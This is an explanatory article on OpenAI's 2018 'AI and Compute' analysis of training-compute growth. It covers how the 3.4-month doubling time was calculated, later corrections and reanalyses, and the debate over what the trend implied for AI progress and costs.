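# OpenAI's 2018 "AI and Compute" analysis and its use by industry and governments

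## What did OpenAI publish in 2018?

On 16 May 2018 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in San Francisco, published *AI and compute*, a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. It estimated that the computing power used by the largest AI projects had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling about every three and a half months. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, where Hernandez also went to work. OpenAI, chipmakers, investors, legislators and government bodies went on to use the estimate. If some of them also spent more because of it, the analysis was partly a self-fulfilling forecast.

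### Training, compute and how to count it

The systems that Amodei and Hernandez measured are neural networks, which use a long chain of arithmetic to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". The chain contains many adjustable numbers, which are arbitrary at first, so the output is useless. Training is the process of setting these numbers. A computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works backwards to find how each number contributed to the error, and shifts every number slightly to reduce it. It does this for a large set of examples, usually many times over. The finished network is called the model, and the single process of computation that produces it is called the training run. Using the model afterwards is called inference and requires separate computation.

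Nearly all of this work consists of additions and multiplications. Compute is the number of these operations a task takes, and each one is called a FLOP, short for "floating-point operation". Anyone who knows a network's design and the length of its training can calculate the total, or estimate it more roughly from the number of chips and the days they ran.

Amodei and Hernandez named three drivers of AI progress: better algorithms, more data and more compute. Only compute has a ready unit. There is no unit for a new algorithm, and data may be photographs, sentences or moves in a simulated game, so a million of one is not obviously worth a million of another. In the podcast interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez said that a company can measure its revenue and costs, whereas AI progress was one of the fuzzier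 things he had ever tried to measure.

Compute is only an input, though, and a count of operations does not show how well they were used. Two years later, Hernandez and Tom Brown addressed this in OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, where they compared compute to money that needs adjusting for inflation, because a fixed amount of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012. The Transformer, a network design for handling language, outperformed a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute. In the interview with Koehler and colleagues, Hernandez said the 2018 analysis made clear that compute deserved some attention and could be measured, but did not settle whether it mattered more than algorithms or data.

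The totals are very large, so Amodei and Hernandez gave them in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s is 10^15 operations per second, so a machine running at that rate for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 operations, which OpenAI rounds to 10^20. Like the kilowatt-hour, the unit is a rate multiplied by a time.

If a steadily growing quantity doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) over t months. A doubling time of 3.4 months therefore means growth of 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5-fold, in a year. The usual yardstick for such figures is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is only 1.4-fold growth in a year. Writers often use the name loosely for the growth of computing power in general.

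### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

The 300,000-fold figure is the ratio of AlphaGo Zero's training compute to AlexNet's. AlexNet, a network for recognising objects in photographs, won a prominent competition in 2012 by a wide margin and took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days to train. AlphaGo Zero, which Google's laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Three hundred thousand times AlexNet's compute is roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or nearly five years of work for a machine running at one petaflop/s. A 300,000-fold increase is a little over 18 doublings, which at 3.4 months each take just over five years, about the gap between the two systems.

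Amodei and Hernandez measured the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because they thought this number was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. Their chart shows 15 systems, including AlphaGo Zero, whose training run used the most compute of any publicly known at the time. They described the trend line as rising by roughly a factor of 10 each year.

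An appendix to "AI and Compute" lists six important, then-recent pieces of research that used modest amounts of compute. One is the Transformer, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total. The Transformer later became the basis of the large language models that used the most training compute.

### Where the growth came from

Amodei and Hernandez divided the history into four periods based on the hardware researchers used for training. Before 2012, few researchers used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed mainly for video games that perform many simple calculations at once. Without GPUs, any result on the chart would have been hard to achieve. From 2012 to 2014, researchers used GPUs, but mostly one to eight at a time, because few had the infrastructure to train on more. Each GPU was rated at one to two trillion operations per second, and a training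 run used 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days of compute.

Between 2014 and 2016, the large projects moved to 10 to 100 GPUs, each rated at 5 to 10 trillion operations per second, and used 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days of compute. They commonly split the work through data parallelism, in which every chip holds a copy of the network and processes different examples. Beyond a certain number of chips, each additional chip helped less, so larger runs had limited value.

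In 2016 and 2017, new methods raised that limit, at least for some applications. With huge batches, a network processes far more examples between adjustments, so more chips can work at the same time. In architecture search, a program tries thousands of network designs, each of which can train on its own chips. In expert iteration, the approach behind AlphaGo Zero, the system searches ahead for good moves and then learns to choose such moves directly, and many games can run at once. Faster connections between chips also helped, as did Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which are designed for neural networks.

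Better chips thus explain part of the growth, but OpenAI attributed the larger part to researchers who repeatedly found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. According to the appendix, AlexNet trained on two GPUs for five or six days, while Neural Architecture Search, a Google project that trained 12,800 candidate networks, ran on 800 GPUs for 28 days. Its chips were about 2.7 times as fast as AlexNet's, but there were 400 times as many of them and they ran for about five times as long. The three factors multiply to roughly 5,400, and chip speed is the smallest.

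Some early coverage reversed this, including Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months*, published the next day, which attributed the increase largely to hardware development. The distinction matters for later arguments about causes because chips have been improving for decades for reasons that have little to do with AI, while the number of chips in a training run depends on someone's decision to buy or rent them.

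Hernandez credited AlexNet with prompting people to start making that decision around 2012. Earlier image-recognition systems relied on rules that experts had assembled by hand. AlexNet, a simpler neural network that took fewer people to build, beat them by a large margin. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that from then on it was clear neural networks would have economically interesting uses. The supply of compute for AI could also grow faster than the supply of researchers. Training a new scientist takes years, while plenty of GPUs were already in cloud data centres and gaming machines, and their owners could quickly turn them over to AI.

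### The stated purpose and the outlook

Near the end of the post, Amodei and Hernandez explained why they had published it. They argued that even a reasonable potential for rapid increases in capability made it critical to start work at once on safety and the malicious use of AI. They wanted policymakers and developers to "get out ahead of these trends". In the opening paragraph, they similarly called for preparing for systems "far outside today's capabilities" for as long as the trend continued. The post ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs at OpenAI. It doesn't urge anyone to buy more chips, although in 2020 Hernandez said such measurements were for people in industry as well as policymakers, researchers and those deciding whether to work on AI.

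"AI and Compute" was more guarded about future growth than many later quotations of its figure suggest. OpenAI saw several reasons why growth might continue. Start-ups were designing chips for AI, and some of the new methods for using chips in parallel could in principle multiply one another's effect. There was also room to spend more, since OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world's hardware budget was a trillion dollars a year. Most neural-network compute went on inference, so companies could redirect existing chips to training or afford far larger fleets. But cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and physics would limit their efficiency.

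From this they concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". This is a weaker claim than predicting that it would continue. They thought several more years possible "if sufficient economic incentive exists", which made the trend's future depend on what companies believed larger models would be worth. They added that past trends are not enough to tell how long growth will last or what will happen while it does.

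### Corrections to the post

The text on OpenAI's website today differs slightly from the May 2018 original. *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, preserves the original wording, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months instead of the current 3.4. AI Impacts posted the page the day after OpenAI published its analysis and noted that it had not verified the calculations.

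The change from 3.5 to 3.4 months appears to be a matter of rounding. Amodei and Hernandez had already given the fitted line's doubling time as 3.43 months in the caption under the original chart, and 3.4 is closer to that figure. The change makes little practical difference, since doubling every 3.5 months means 10.8-fold growth a year and doubling every 3.4 months means 11.5-fold growth.

The other correction, to the doubling period for Moore's law, changed the comparison more. Amodei and Hernandez first used 18 months, which implied a 12-fold rise in compute since 2012. The revised text uses two years and gives a 7-fold rise. Both results fit a span of about five and a half years. The correction raised the factor by which AI training had outgrown Moore's law from 25,000 to about 43,000, without any new evidence about AI. OpenAI noted the correction in a footnote to the sentence.

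On 10 July 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) still used the 3.5-month figure to analyse how long such growth could last. By 11 November 2019, journalists were quoting 3.4 months. OpenAI probably revised the figure between those dates, so a document that gives 3.5 months most likely draws, directly or indirectly, on the earlier text.

### The 2019 addendum

OpenAI extended the analysis to earlier years in an addendum to the same post. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) lists the addendum in its references under Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, with the date November 2019. A news report covered it on 11 November, so it must have appeared in the first eleven days of the month.

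Sastry and colleagues estimated the compute behind ten or so older systems, beginning in 1959 with the perceptron, an early neural network. They found that compute doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, and every 3.4 months after that. Hernandez later said the "clear kink" where the two trend lines meet was a sign that something different had begun. Sastry and colleagues thought the pattern was probably due to both how much compute earlier researchers could use and how much anyone was willing to spend on scaling up experiments, but they warned against drawing a strong conclusion from these data alone.

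The estimates for older systems are much rougher than those for newer ones. Sastry and colleagues aimed to get the older ones right within a factor of ten, while Amodei and Hernandez had aimed for a factor of two or three. Even so, the two-year doubling is consistent with the work of Sevilla and colleagues, who fitted a line to 19 systems from 1952 to 2010 and found a doubling time of 21 months, with a plausible range of 17 to 29.

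Sastry and colleagues also saw little trace in the compute record of the booms and "AI winters" (periods when funding and interest collapsed) that people usually describe in the history of AI investment. This finding is less secure than the first. They counted only systems that learn, which excluded expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules that they say attracted substantial investment in that era. The record also has only about ten points over half a century, each uncertain by a factor of ten, so a lull of a few years could easily go unseen.

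The addendum, which also included a call for more academic research funding, brought the figure back into the news. Hao (2019) titled an article *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times faster*, where the seven comes from dividing one doubling time, 24 months, by the other, 3.4 months. (It is unrelated to the 7-fold growth in the corrected opening paragraph, which is what Moore's law alone would have produced since 2012.) Hao also wrote that compute had risen 300,000-fold "in the last seven years", but the newest systems on the chart were still AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, both from 2017. Hao noted that more recent models, such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's own GPT-2, were missing. Sastry and colleagues described the fast era as running "from 2012 to now", but they had added no training runs from 2018 or 2019 to show whether growth was still that fast.

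## How was the 3.4-month doubling time calculated?

Amodei and Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 systems, plotted the estimates against time and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line gives the 3.4-month doubling time. For most systems, they counted operations from the design of the network. For the rest, they worked from the number of chips and how many days the chips ran. They used both methods where they could as a check, and confirmed most of the results with the researchers who had published the systems.

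### Counting the operations

Each step of training begins with a forward pass, in which the network turns an example into an output. Nearly all of the arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The number of these multiply-add pairs can be calculated from the network's design, and researchers sometimes report it in their papers. OpenAI counted each pair as two operations, then multiplied by three to include the backward pass, which traces the error back through the network. *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that the factor is three because the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass in many network designs. OpenAI then multiplied the result by the number of training examples and the number of epochs, or complete passes through those examples.

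OpenAI's example is ResNet, an image-recognition network from Microsoft. It needs 11.4 billion multiply-add pairs per image and trained on 1.2 million images for 128 epochs:

11.4 × 10^9 pairs × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 images × 128 epochs ≈ 10^19 operations ≈ 0.12 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI made no adjustment for numerical precision and ignored ensembles, in which researchers train several networks and combine their answers. When a paper contains the necessary details, different people using this method get similar estimates. For example, Epoch AI counted about 7.0 × 10^18 operations for the Transformer, working layer by layer. That is 0.081 petaflop/s-days, compared with OpenAI's 0.089.

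### Estimating from chips and days

Where a paper lacked those details, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the days of training and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Utilisation is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. OpenAI usually assumed 33 per cent for GPUs and 17 per cent for CPUs, based on its own experience. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs spread over many chips, but it prefers to count operations because that doesn't require assuming a utilisation.

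AlexNet can be worked both ways. It trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second:

2 GPUs × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The count of operations uses AlexNet's 0.75 billion multiply-add pairs per image:

1.2 × 10^6 images × 90 epochs × 0.75 × 10^9 pairs × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 operations ≈ 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

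OpenAI rounded intermediate results, so the factors shown multiply to slightly different totals. The two answers differ by about 7 per cent. The count implies that the GPUs ran at about 31 per cent of their peak speed, close to the assumed 33 per cent.

OpenAI published both calculations for four other systems. Seq2Seq translates text, VGG recognises images, and Deep Speech 2, which Amodei had helped build, recognises speech. All figures are in petaflop/s-days.

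| System | From counted operations | From chips and days |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 |

The largest gap is a factor of 1.4, but the agreement is slightly weaker than this suggests. For Deep Speech 2, OpenAI assumed 50 per cent utilisation, and its usual 33 per cent would have given 0.16, about half the counted figure. For Seq2Seq, the inputs OpenAI published for the count multiply to 0.13 rather than 0.085, so either an input or the result is probably wrong. Both discrepancies are within the factor of two or three that OpenAI was aiming for.

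OpenAI's estimate for Google's 2016 Neural Machine Translation system was much rougher. OpenAI had chip figures for a nine-day training run on 96 GPUs, which comes to about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. But the version that Google put into production had learned from 100 to 1,000 times as much data, in one epoch instead of ten, so it should have needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI took the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, and arrived at 79 petaflop/s-days. The limits themselves would give 24 and 240, so this step alone could make the estimate wrong by a factor of three in either direction, before any error in the utilisation. Epoch AI's current list of training runs still seems to use this estimate, since its figure for the same system, 6.6 × 10^21 operations, is the product of OpenAI's inputs.

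### From the estimates to a doubling time

The simplest way to get a doubling time is to compare the two systems in the headline. OpenAI printed no working for AlphaGo Zero. Carey, who thanked Hernandez for discussions, put it at 1,860 petaflop/s-days in a note, and iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*, a news report on the post, gave a figure of around 1,800. The rest is short:

- 1,860 ÷ 0.0058 ≈ 320,000, which OpenAI reported as "more than 300,000x".
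- The base-2 logarithm of 320,000 is 18.3, so compute doubled 18.3 times.
- AlexNet dates from the end of September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero from mid-October 2017, about 61 months later.
- 61 ÷ 18.3 ≈ 3.3 months per doubling.

This is close to the published 3.4 months, but OpenAI got its figure by fitting a line to all the points on its chart. The chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, meaning each step up multiplies compute by the same factor, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. A fitted line runs as close as possible to all the points together and usually misses most of them. Its slope depends on every system, including the 13 that the endpoint calculation ignores. The 300,000-fold rise and the 3.4-month doubling time, which OpenAI gave side by side, therefore come from different calculations. At the line's more exact doubling time of 3.43 months, compute would have risen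 only about 210,000-fold in the same 61 months.

The published totals allow a rough check of the 3.4-month figure. OpenAI published calculations for 11 of the 15 systems, all except GoogLeNet, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and its own program for the video game Dota 2. Adding Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero makes 12. A least-squares line through these 12 estimates, plotted by publication date, has a doubling time of about 3.3 months. The three missing systems could easily account for the difference from 3.4 months.

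### Why errors in single estimates matter little

The trend covers more than five orders of magnitude, so a twofold or threefold error in one system's compute changes the doubling time only slightly. If AlphaGo Zero's total is wrong by a factor of three, that adds or removes 1.6 doublings out of 18.3, and the endpoint calculation gives a doubling time between 3.1 and 3.6 months. If AlexNet's total is also wrong by a factor of three, in the opposite direction, the range widens to between 2.8 and 4.0 months, which still means that compute grew at least eightfold a year. The same errors matter much more over shorter periods. Compute only tripled from VGG in 2014 to Deep Speech 2 in 2015, so one threefold error could account for all of that growth.

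An error of the same proportion in every system's estimate does not affect the doubling time. If the true utilisation was 25 per cent throughout, every estimate based on chips and days would be too high by the same proportion, and correcting them would lower the fitted line without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks over time would change the slope. Utilisation might, for example, have fallen as researchers moved from two chips to hundreds, which would make the later totals too high and the growth look too fast. The comparison for Neural Architecture Search, where the estimate based on 800 GPUs was 1.4 times the counted total, is compatible with this, but it would take a much larger drift to change the doubling time substantially.

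### Choosing the systems and the end date

The endpoint calculation is far more sensitive to the choice of end date. Each calculation in the table starts from AlexNet and ends with the system on OpenAI's chart that held the record at the date shown.

| End of the period | Record run, in petaflop/s-days | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Deep Speech 2, 0.30 | 6.7 months |
| September 2016 | Neural Machine Translation, 79 | 3.5 months |
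| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, 1,860 | 3.3 months |
| May 2018 | AlphaGo Zero, 1,860 | 3.7 months |

The same chart drawn at the end of 2015 would have shown growth about half as fast in doublings per year. The last two rows differ only because seven months passed without a larger run. The record then less than doubled in the three years to 2021, according to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021). A later end date would therefore have lengthened the doubling time again.

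The choice of systems matters as much. OpenAI looked for systems that were fairly prominent, used a lot of compute for their time, and were documented well enough to estimate that compute. These criteria exclude any large commercial run that a company kept to itself, and OpenAI thought runs on AlphaGo Zero's scale might already be happening in production. They also exclude important results that used relatively little compute, including the Transformer.

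Leaving the Transformer out is reasonable if the aim is to follow the largest runs. Including it would have flattened the line, but only by mixing record runs with ordinary research. However, OpenAI did not apply its rule strictly. The chart includes DQN, which DeepMind trained to play Atari video games in 2013. DQN used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's total, more than a year after AlexNet. OpenAI left out a 2014 translation paper, *Learning to Align and Translate*, as an example of modest compute, although its training run was more than 600 times as large as DQN's.

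DQN is a very low point near the start of the chart, which makes the fitted line steeper. Removing it from the 12 published totals lengthens the doubling time from 3.3 to about 3.6 months. Removing AlphaGo Zero instead gives 3.7 months, and removing both gives 4.2. At 4.2 months, compute still grows about sevenfold a year, compared with more than elevenfold at 3.4.

OpenAI also had some freedom in deciding what counted as one training run. Its stated measure was the compute used to train a single model, but for Neural Architecture Search it added up the compute used to train all 12,800 candidate networks. Each took about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, less than a third of AlexNet's total. The sum is a fair measure of the compute the project used, but it doesn't show that anyone in 2016 was training a single network on that scale.

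### The 2022 reanalysis

Sevilla and colleagues had about twice as many systems as OpenAI for the same period. They chose "milestone" systems, which had to learn from data, report experiments, advance the state of the art and meet at least one test of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations. Systems did not need high compute to qualify, although a few that used exceptionally little for their time were dropped. Where a paper did not give a system's training compute, they estimated it with OpenAI's two methods.

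From AlexNet to AlphaZero, in December 2017, Sevilla and colleagues had 31 systems and found a doubling time of 3.7 months. (One sentence in the paper dates AlphaZero to December 2018, but the table has the correct year.) This supports the original figure well, given how differently they chose the systems. The estimate is imprecise, however. Publication date accounted for only about half of the variation in compute on the logarithmic scale. To measure the uncertainty, they drew 1,000 random samples from their dataset, multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two, and fitted a new line each time. The middle 95 per cent of the results ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months, or from roughly 20-fold to 4-fold growth in a year. OpenAI's post gave no such range.

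Sevilla and colleagues then separated out seven systems that used far more compute than others of about the same date, beginning with DeepMind's first AlphaGo in 2015. Compute doubled every 3.0 months among these seven and every 4.5 months among the other 24. The researchers believed that companies had begun a new series of very expensive projects in late 2015, and that Amodei and Hernandez had fitted one line through two separate trends. They preferred this explanation to a single trend that later slowed, partly because the compute used by ordinary systems kept growing at about the same rate after 2017.

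The division is plausible but rests on a judgement. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large systems by eye, then set a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice, and they say that other readings of the data are possible. The 3.0-month doubling time also covers a period of only 27 months. The first and last systems in that period both came from DeepMind's work on board games, so the fast growth may owe a good deal to how much one laboratory was willing to spend on one line of research.

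### The AlphaGo problem

AlphaGo Zero was unusual both in the amount of compute it used and in how it used it. AlexNet trained on photographs that people had already labelled, but AlphaGo Zero generated its own examples by playing against itself, running the network many times per move to search ahead. Most of the computation went into these games, and comparatively little into adjusting the network. In its 2024 review of training compute, Epoch AI called AlphaGo Zero and its close predecessor AlphaGo Master "non-central examples of modern machine learning" and left both out of its preferred estimate for the largest models. It found that the pair "single-handedly warp the trend", with faster growth before their release and slower growth after it. Epoch AI also excluded them from a later comparison of Chinese and other models.

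OpenAI's chart ends when the distortion was greatest. Without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the record in October 2017 is still the 79 petaflop/s-days of Google's translation system from the year before. Compute would then have doubled 13.7 times in 61 months, or once every 4.4 months, and grown about 14,000-fold instead of 300,000-fold. The translation estimate is also the one that depends on the guessed factor of 32.

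In a dataset that continues past 2017, the AlphaGo systems have the opposite effect, because they come near the start and make later growth look slower. Sevilla and colleagues tested this on record runs from 2016 to 2022. With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, the doubling time was 8.5 months according to their table, but a year according to their text. Without them, it was 7.5 months and the trend line fit the data much better. The number of record runs also rose from seven to nine, since some later systems had missed the record only because AlphaGo Zero had used so much compute.

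Even AlphaGo Zero's total is unsettled. Epoch AI's current list gives it 6.5 × 10^20 operations, or 7.5 petaflop/s-days, about 1/250 of OpenAI's figure. The gap is probably due to a difference in definition, and if Epoch AI left out the self-play games, that would explain much of it. OpenAI's broader count makes more sense for measuring what it takes to produce a model, because AlphaGo Zero would have had nothing to learn from without those games. With Epoch AI's figure, compute rose only about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months.

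## What did readers conclude about the future of AI?

People who accepted OpenAI's figure drew opposite conclusions from it. Some thought very capable AI was closer than they had supposed. Others thought recent progress had taken far more compute than anyone had realised and could not continue at the same pace. Much of the argument was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

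### Faster growth or poorer returns?

*On AI and Compute*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2019, sets out the optimistic reading. Moore's law had led to personal computers, mobile phones and the internet, so if the compute used for AI was doubling more than five times as fast, huge advances should follow soon. This argument assumes that more compute makes AI better, and OpenAI had reported that it seemed to do so predictably in many domains at the time. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that near-term AGI was plausible.

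Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that OpenAI's data could just as easily support pessimism. The post had changed people's estimates of how much compute AI had used, but not what AI systems could do. He reasoned that if compute had grown faster than people thought, its returns were lower than they thought and its growth was harder to sustain. Garfinkel concluded that if compute was a main driver of progress, people should expect progress to slow fairly soon and expect to be underwhelmed by how far AI had come by then.

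The pessimistic conclusion depends on the rapid growth in compute ending, because lower returns to each doubling don't imply a slowdown by themselves. Suppose someone had believed that the largest training runs had followed Moore's law since AlexNet. They would have counted about 2.5 doublings by the time of AlphaGo Zero, when there had really been about 18. If compute was responsible for all the progress, each doubling had achieved only about a seventh of what this person supposed. But there were also about seven times as many doublings, so progress should continue at its old pace for as long as compute keeps growing at that rate. If growth falls back to Moore's law, progress drops to about a seventh of that pace.

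Garfinkel saw this as roughly the default interpretation, because people usually worry when a field needs ever more resources to keep advancing. Drug companies, for example, have developed new medicines at a steady rate while their research spending has grown exponentially. He argued that anyone who wanted to treat AI differently should give clear reasons.

*On AI and Compute* offers one possible reason, based on an equation: capability equals compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If compute is higher than people thought, either capability is higher too or the algorithms are worse. Garfinkel's argument treats capability as known. According to the essay, nobody can observe capability that precisely, so estimates of it could rise somewhat, although lowering one's opinion of the algorithms is probably the right default. The essay estimates that AlphaZero used about as much compute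 as a blackbird's brain would in 18 years. One commenter replied that blackbirds seemed vastly more impressive, since they cope with the real world and don't need millions of practice games. If the compute comparison is roughly right, the commenter's point supports Garfinkel's view that the algorithms were poor.

Garfinkel also described an argument that would make the optimistic reading work. It has three parts:

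- an estimate of the minimum compute needed to match the human brain, based on evidence other than AI's recent returns on compute
- a forecast that this much compute will be available before growth reaches its limits
- a case that having it would be nearly enough to train systems that can do a large share of what people do.

Faster growth would then bring the threshold closer, perhaps from ten years away to five. Garfinkel thought it would be very difficult to make all three parts convincing. He added that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects and would matter much less if progress depended on the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

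### Carey's estimate of when the money would run out

In July 2018, several months before Garfinkel's piece, Carey estimated how long the trend could last and how its compute would compare with the brain's. He started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary runs. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had said the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too. Renting the chips at Google's public rate would also have cost about $35 million, but Carey assumed Google's internal cost was a tenth of that.

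At the original doubling time of 3.5 months, compute grew tenfold every 0.97 years. Costs grew a little more slowly because the price of compute was falling, by a factor of ten every 4 years over the long run but only every 12 years or so recently. Carey combined these rates and found that the cost of the largest training run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

For an upper limit on spending, he looked at the most expensive technical projects in US history. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 1 per cent of a year's gross domestic product (GDP), and NASA's budget reached about 0.5 per cent during the Apollo programme. In 2018, 1 per cent of US GDP was about $200 billion, or 20,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero. If the trend continued, a single training run would cost that much in five to six years. Companies would have to stop sooner, because Amazon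 and Google each spent roughly $20 billion a year on research and development, and a run would cost that much in about 3.5 to 4.5 years.

Carey made a small error in his calculation by treating 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, when it is the number of years each tenfold increase takes. Correcting this strengthens his conclusion. Costs then rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, reaching $20 billion after 3.5 to 4.2 years and $200 billion after 4.5 to 5.5 years.

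Errors in the other inputs don't matter much either, because costs grow so quickly. If AlphaGo Zero had cost only $1 million, the limits would be reached little more than a year later. Specialised chips that made compute 1,000 times cheaper would add three to four years, which is how Carey arrived at a maximum of ten years for the trend. For the trend to continue after that, the whole economy would have to grow about tenfold a year. His limits were also generous, since they allowed a company to spend its entire research budget on one training run. On these figures, the trend would become too expensive for companies before the end of the five further years of growth that Brockman had forecast to Congress.

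### Comparisons with the brain

Carey then compared the compute that the trend would deliver with the amount needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. He reasoned that an AI with this much compute should be able to learn what an 18-year-old can, if it learned as efficiently as a person and had similar data and built-in knowledge. He used a range of estimates for the brain's compute that AI Impacts had collected.

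| Estimate | Operations per second | Petaflop/s-days for 18 years | When the trend would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 3 × 10^13 | 200 | Before AlphaGo Zero |
| Median | 10^18 | 7 million | Within 3.5 years |
| Highest | 10^25 | 7 × 10^13 | Not before growth had to stop |

He also considered two harder milestones. AlphaGo Zero had needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which would take a person roughly 300 years at an hour per game. The trend would have to continue for another 14 months to provide enough compute to simulate a brain for that long. Simulating the entire evolution of nervous systems would remain out of reach for decades.

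Estimates for the brain differ by a factor of more than 10^11, because they depend on how much biological detail a simulation needs. The lowest comes from comparing computer vision programs with the retina, and the highest from simulating the brain's chemistry. Carey acknowledged that a brain may use only a fraction of the computation needed to simulate it. For this reason, *On AI and Compute* treated figures of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second as better estimates. With those figures, the 18-year milestone would come much sooner.

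Even a precise figure for the brain would not show whether AI could learn as efficiently as a person, which was the third part of the argument Garfinkel described. Later events suggest that this gap in the argument is serious. The largest training run known to Epoch AI by 2026, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. That is close to Carey's median for 18 years of brain simulation, a level the 2018 trend would have reached in 2021. Yet Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) still treated AGI as a future development, with current forecasts ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If Carey's median is about right, that much compute was not enough to produce AGI with the algorithms of the time.

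### Lohn and Musser's projection to 2026

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022) repeated the cost calculation with newer prices in a report also titled *AI and Compute*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling trend to the end of 2021, when a training run would use just over a million petaflop/s-days. At Google's rental price for its TPU chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day, that run would cost more than $450 million.

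They initially assumed that this price would stay constant and that anyone with enough money could get the chips. They also assumed that the chips would always run at their maximum advertised speed. This made their costs too low, but they wanted to avoid overstating how soon the trend would become unaffordable. Continuing the line gave these dates:

| Cost of a single training run | Date |
|---|---|
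| $3.5 billion, the cost of the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | October 2022 |
| $13.25 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson | May 2023 |
| $450 billion, their figure for a year of the Apollo programme at today's scale | October 2024 |
| The entire US GDP | June 2026 |

The Apollo figure is based on the programme taking 2.2 per cent of GDP a year. This looks about four times too high, since Carey put NASA's whole budget at about 0.5 per cent of GDP at its peak. But costs on this trend quadruple in about seven months, so correcting the figure would only bring that date forward to early 2024.

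Cheaper compute would make just as little difference. If its price halved every four years, a training run would cost as much as US GDP in November 2026 instead of June 2026. If the price halved every two years, it would happen in May 2027. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years.

The supply of chips implied a similar deadline. They estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. By the end of 2025, a single training run that followed the trend would need every chip in every data centre for three years. If they had underestimated the supply by a factor of ten, the trend would reach that point only a year later. A third problem was that the largest models no longer fitted on one chip. Developers had to divide each model among many chips, which then spent time passing results to one another.

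Lohn and Musser thought the slowdown might already have begun. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had used only about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of training compute, while the trend line predicted 20,000 for the largest model at the time of its release in 2020. They expected future progress to rely more on better algorithms and less on larger training runs, and advised governments to focus more on attracting and training researchers.

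Lohn and Musser's calculation shows convincingly that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, and the trend did break, as they expected. In July 2026, about when the projected cost would have exceeded the size of the US economy, the most expensive known run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data. But the calculation doesn't show that growth would become slow. Companies went on training much larger models, and Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

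### Hernandez's modest update

In his 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues, Hernandez was more cautious about his own result than many of its readers were. He said it had been "a modest update towards more progress", but that the conclusion wasn't obvious. He agreed that if compute was driving progress and stopped growing, progress would slow.

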